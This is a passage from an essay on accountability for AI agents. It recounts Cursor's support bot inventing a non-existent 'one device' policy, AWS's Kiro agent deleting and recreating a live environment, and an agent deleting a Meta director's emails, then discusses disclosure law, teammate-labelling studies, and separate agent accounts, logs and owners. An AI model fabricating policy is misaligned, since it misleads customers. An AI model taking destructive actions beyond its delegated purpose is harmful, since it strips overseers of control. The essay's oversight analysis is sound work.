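In April 2025, users of the coding tool Cursor found that it logged them out when they changed devices. Those who wrote to customer support got an email from "Sam" saying that this was expected. According to eWeek, the email said that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

The policy did not exist, and Sam was an AI. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that the news spread quickly among developers, some of whom said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell then explained on Reddit that the message was an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". A security update had caused the logouts. The company refunded affected users and began labelling AI-generated support replies.

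Customers mistook Sam for a human, and they also assumed that Sam, a bot that answered routine questions, could explain company policy. The second assumption was reasonable because the reply came through an official channel. Labelling Sam as an AI would have made some people more sceptical, but customers still would not have known whether the company stood behind the answer.

A label also doesn't show when a person will step in. In *Are the email addresses published by Cursor not manually processed?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a customer complains of getting only AI replies. The customer was advised to ask explicitly for a human review, which might take several more messages, but answered that they had already sent several emails. This is one person's complaint, but it shows that someone can know they are dealing with an AI and still not know who will respond.

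### Kiro and the engineer's permissions

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a live system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The report said that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which was normally required.

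Amazon disputed this account in a blog post, *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false".

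A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

The permissions were too broad in both accounts, which differ mainly in what they call the cause. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the same system. But a company that gives an engineer broad access relies on that engineer's judgment about when to use it, which an agent does not inherit along with the access. Kiro's default prompt could have supplied some of that judgment. Neither account makes clear whether someone approved the deletion or had let Kiro act without asking, though an AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an agent work "without intervention".

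Nobody has suggested that the team mistook Kiro for a human. Wang and colleagues classify the case as an "overextension of delegated authority", meaning that permission given for one purpose extended to another, rather than as an unclear role. They say that Kiro bypassed the two-person check, whereas the account in The Decoder implies that the check did not apply. The remedy depends on which account is correct, because preventing an agent from evading a safeguard is different from making sure that someone has switched the safeguard on.

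Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Decoder argues that adding this rule only afterwards is hard to reconcile with the claim of user error, but the argument is fairly weak because a second reviewer is a normal precaution against human mistakes. The Stack makes the better point that AWS did not specify who counts as a "peer". If another AI agent could do the review, the rule would add a check but no person who can answer for the change.

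### What disclosure can and cannot do

The simplest remedy is to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to build this notice into AI systems that interact directly with people. The notice must come no later than the first interaction. Providers need not give one if the fact would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, and some law-enforcement uses are exempt.

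The duty would probably cover a support agent like Sam if it wrote to customers in the EU. But it does not require the notice to state whether the AI can change company policy or who can stop it, and it does not expressly require a new notice each time a conversation passes between an AI and a person. An agent like Kiro that changes a server without talking to the people affected may fall outside this part of the law.

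Disclosure can also make cooperation worse. *Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition*, by Schelble and colleagues, studied how believing a teammate is an AI affects people. According to the summary in *A Critique of Human-Autonomous Team Dynamics* (2023), individuals who believed this performed worse, although on the hardest tasks their groups did better than groups who thought the teammate was human. The summary also gives a slightly higher total score for teams with a supposed AI, 363 against 358, so the overall effect on performance is unclear.

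People's belief about whether a teammate was a human or an AI also changed how well they thought their team shared an understanding, but it had no significant effect on how similar the teammates' mental models were. This is the closest any of these experiments came to studying mode confusion, and it suggests that labeling a teammate as human or AI can change how people feel about their team without changing what they know.

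Another possible problem is that people leave the work to the machine. *The art of compensation (2022)* modelled groups in which simulated people knew what their AI teammates would contribute. When the AI agents contributed enough to reach the group's goal, the simulated people stopped contributing. When the agents contributed less and the risk was high, the simulated people contributed more. They adopted whatever behaviour benefited them most, so the model shows an incentive but not how real teams behave.

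Suspicion alone may do some harm. Yan, Han and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hohenstein and others in which people were less satisfied when they suspected that an AI had written a message, even though the AI had improved the communication.

In the Berlin experiment, by contrast, the label led people to help more. These findings are compatible, because extra attention is useful when an AI is failing but wasted when it is working well. The label's possible drawbacks don't justify hiding an AI, since a team that wrongly thinks a person is watching won't know to arrange for one. But they suggest that designers should test what people do after reading the label.

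The label should probably state the AI's role as well. From "Alex (AI, reports faults, cannot restart servers)", the engineers would get the answer to the question that left them waiting. A broad description such as "teammate" or "tool" is less useful because colleagues can't tell from it what the AI will do next. Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues, in *Working With AI*, asked 217 people to imagine working with an AI presented as one or the other, and found that their sense of team cohesion depended on which they perceived it to be.

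### Accounts, logs and owners

The other remedies deal with authority. None of the experiments above tested them, so the case for them rests on the incidents and on how the systems work.

An agent can have its own account and credentials (the passwords or keys that give it access). An administrator can then limit the agent more tightly than the engineer who uses it, and can switch it off without locking the engineer out. If Kiro had used a separate account with no permission to delete live systems, the engineer's unexpectedly broad access would not have mattered. But a separate account with the same permissions would have changed only the name in the log. The agent must also be unable to reach the engineer's credentials, which may be stored on the same computer.

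Separate accounts make accurate attribution possible, but a single name is rarely enough. In the server example, a useful entry would record that Alex restarted the server, that Priya had set Alex to do so, and that nobody approved this particular restart. Naming only Priya would be misleading, and the others would not know whom to call if the entry listed only "AI".

Code history has the same difficulty. In one of the coding-agent episodes, a user's email address appeared on changes the agent had saved. Wang and colleagues find the opposite problem in a lawsuit against GitHub, whose Copilot assistant suggests code. A developer who accepts a suggestion can't tell whether it is new or copied from someone else's project, and nothing in the code records this. Marking a change as AI-assisted would help later readers know where to look, but it wouldn't show how carefully anyone had checked the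 change. Many developers approve agents' actions without looking closely, so a record of approval is weak evidence of review.

Logs are also mostly useful after an emergency. During one, people need to know whom to call, which is the purpose of naming a human owner for each agent. The owner has to be reachable, know what the agent is doing, and have a way to stop it. The Meta director whose agent deleted her emails was clearly its owner, but she could not stop it from her phone.

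An agent may also work through the night while its owner sleeps, so someone else has to take over ownership. The pilots' spoken exchange would suit this hand-off well.
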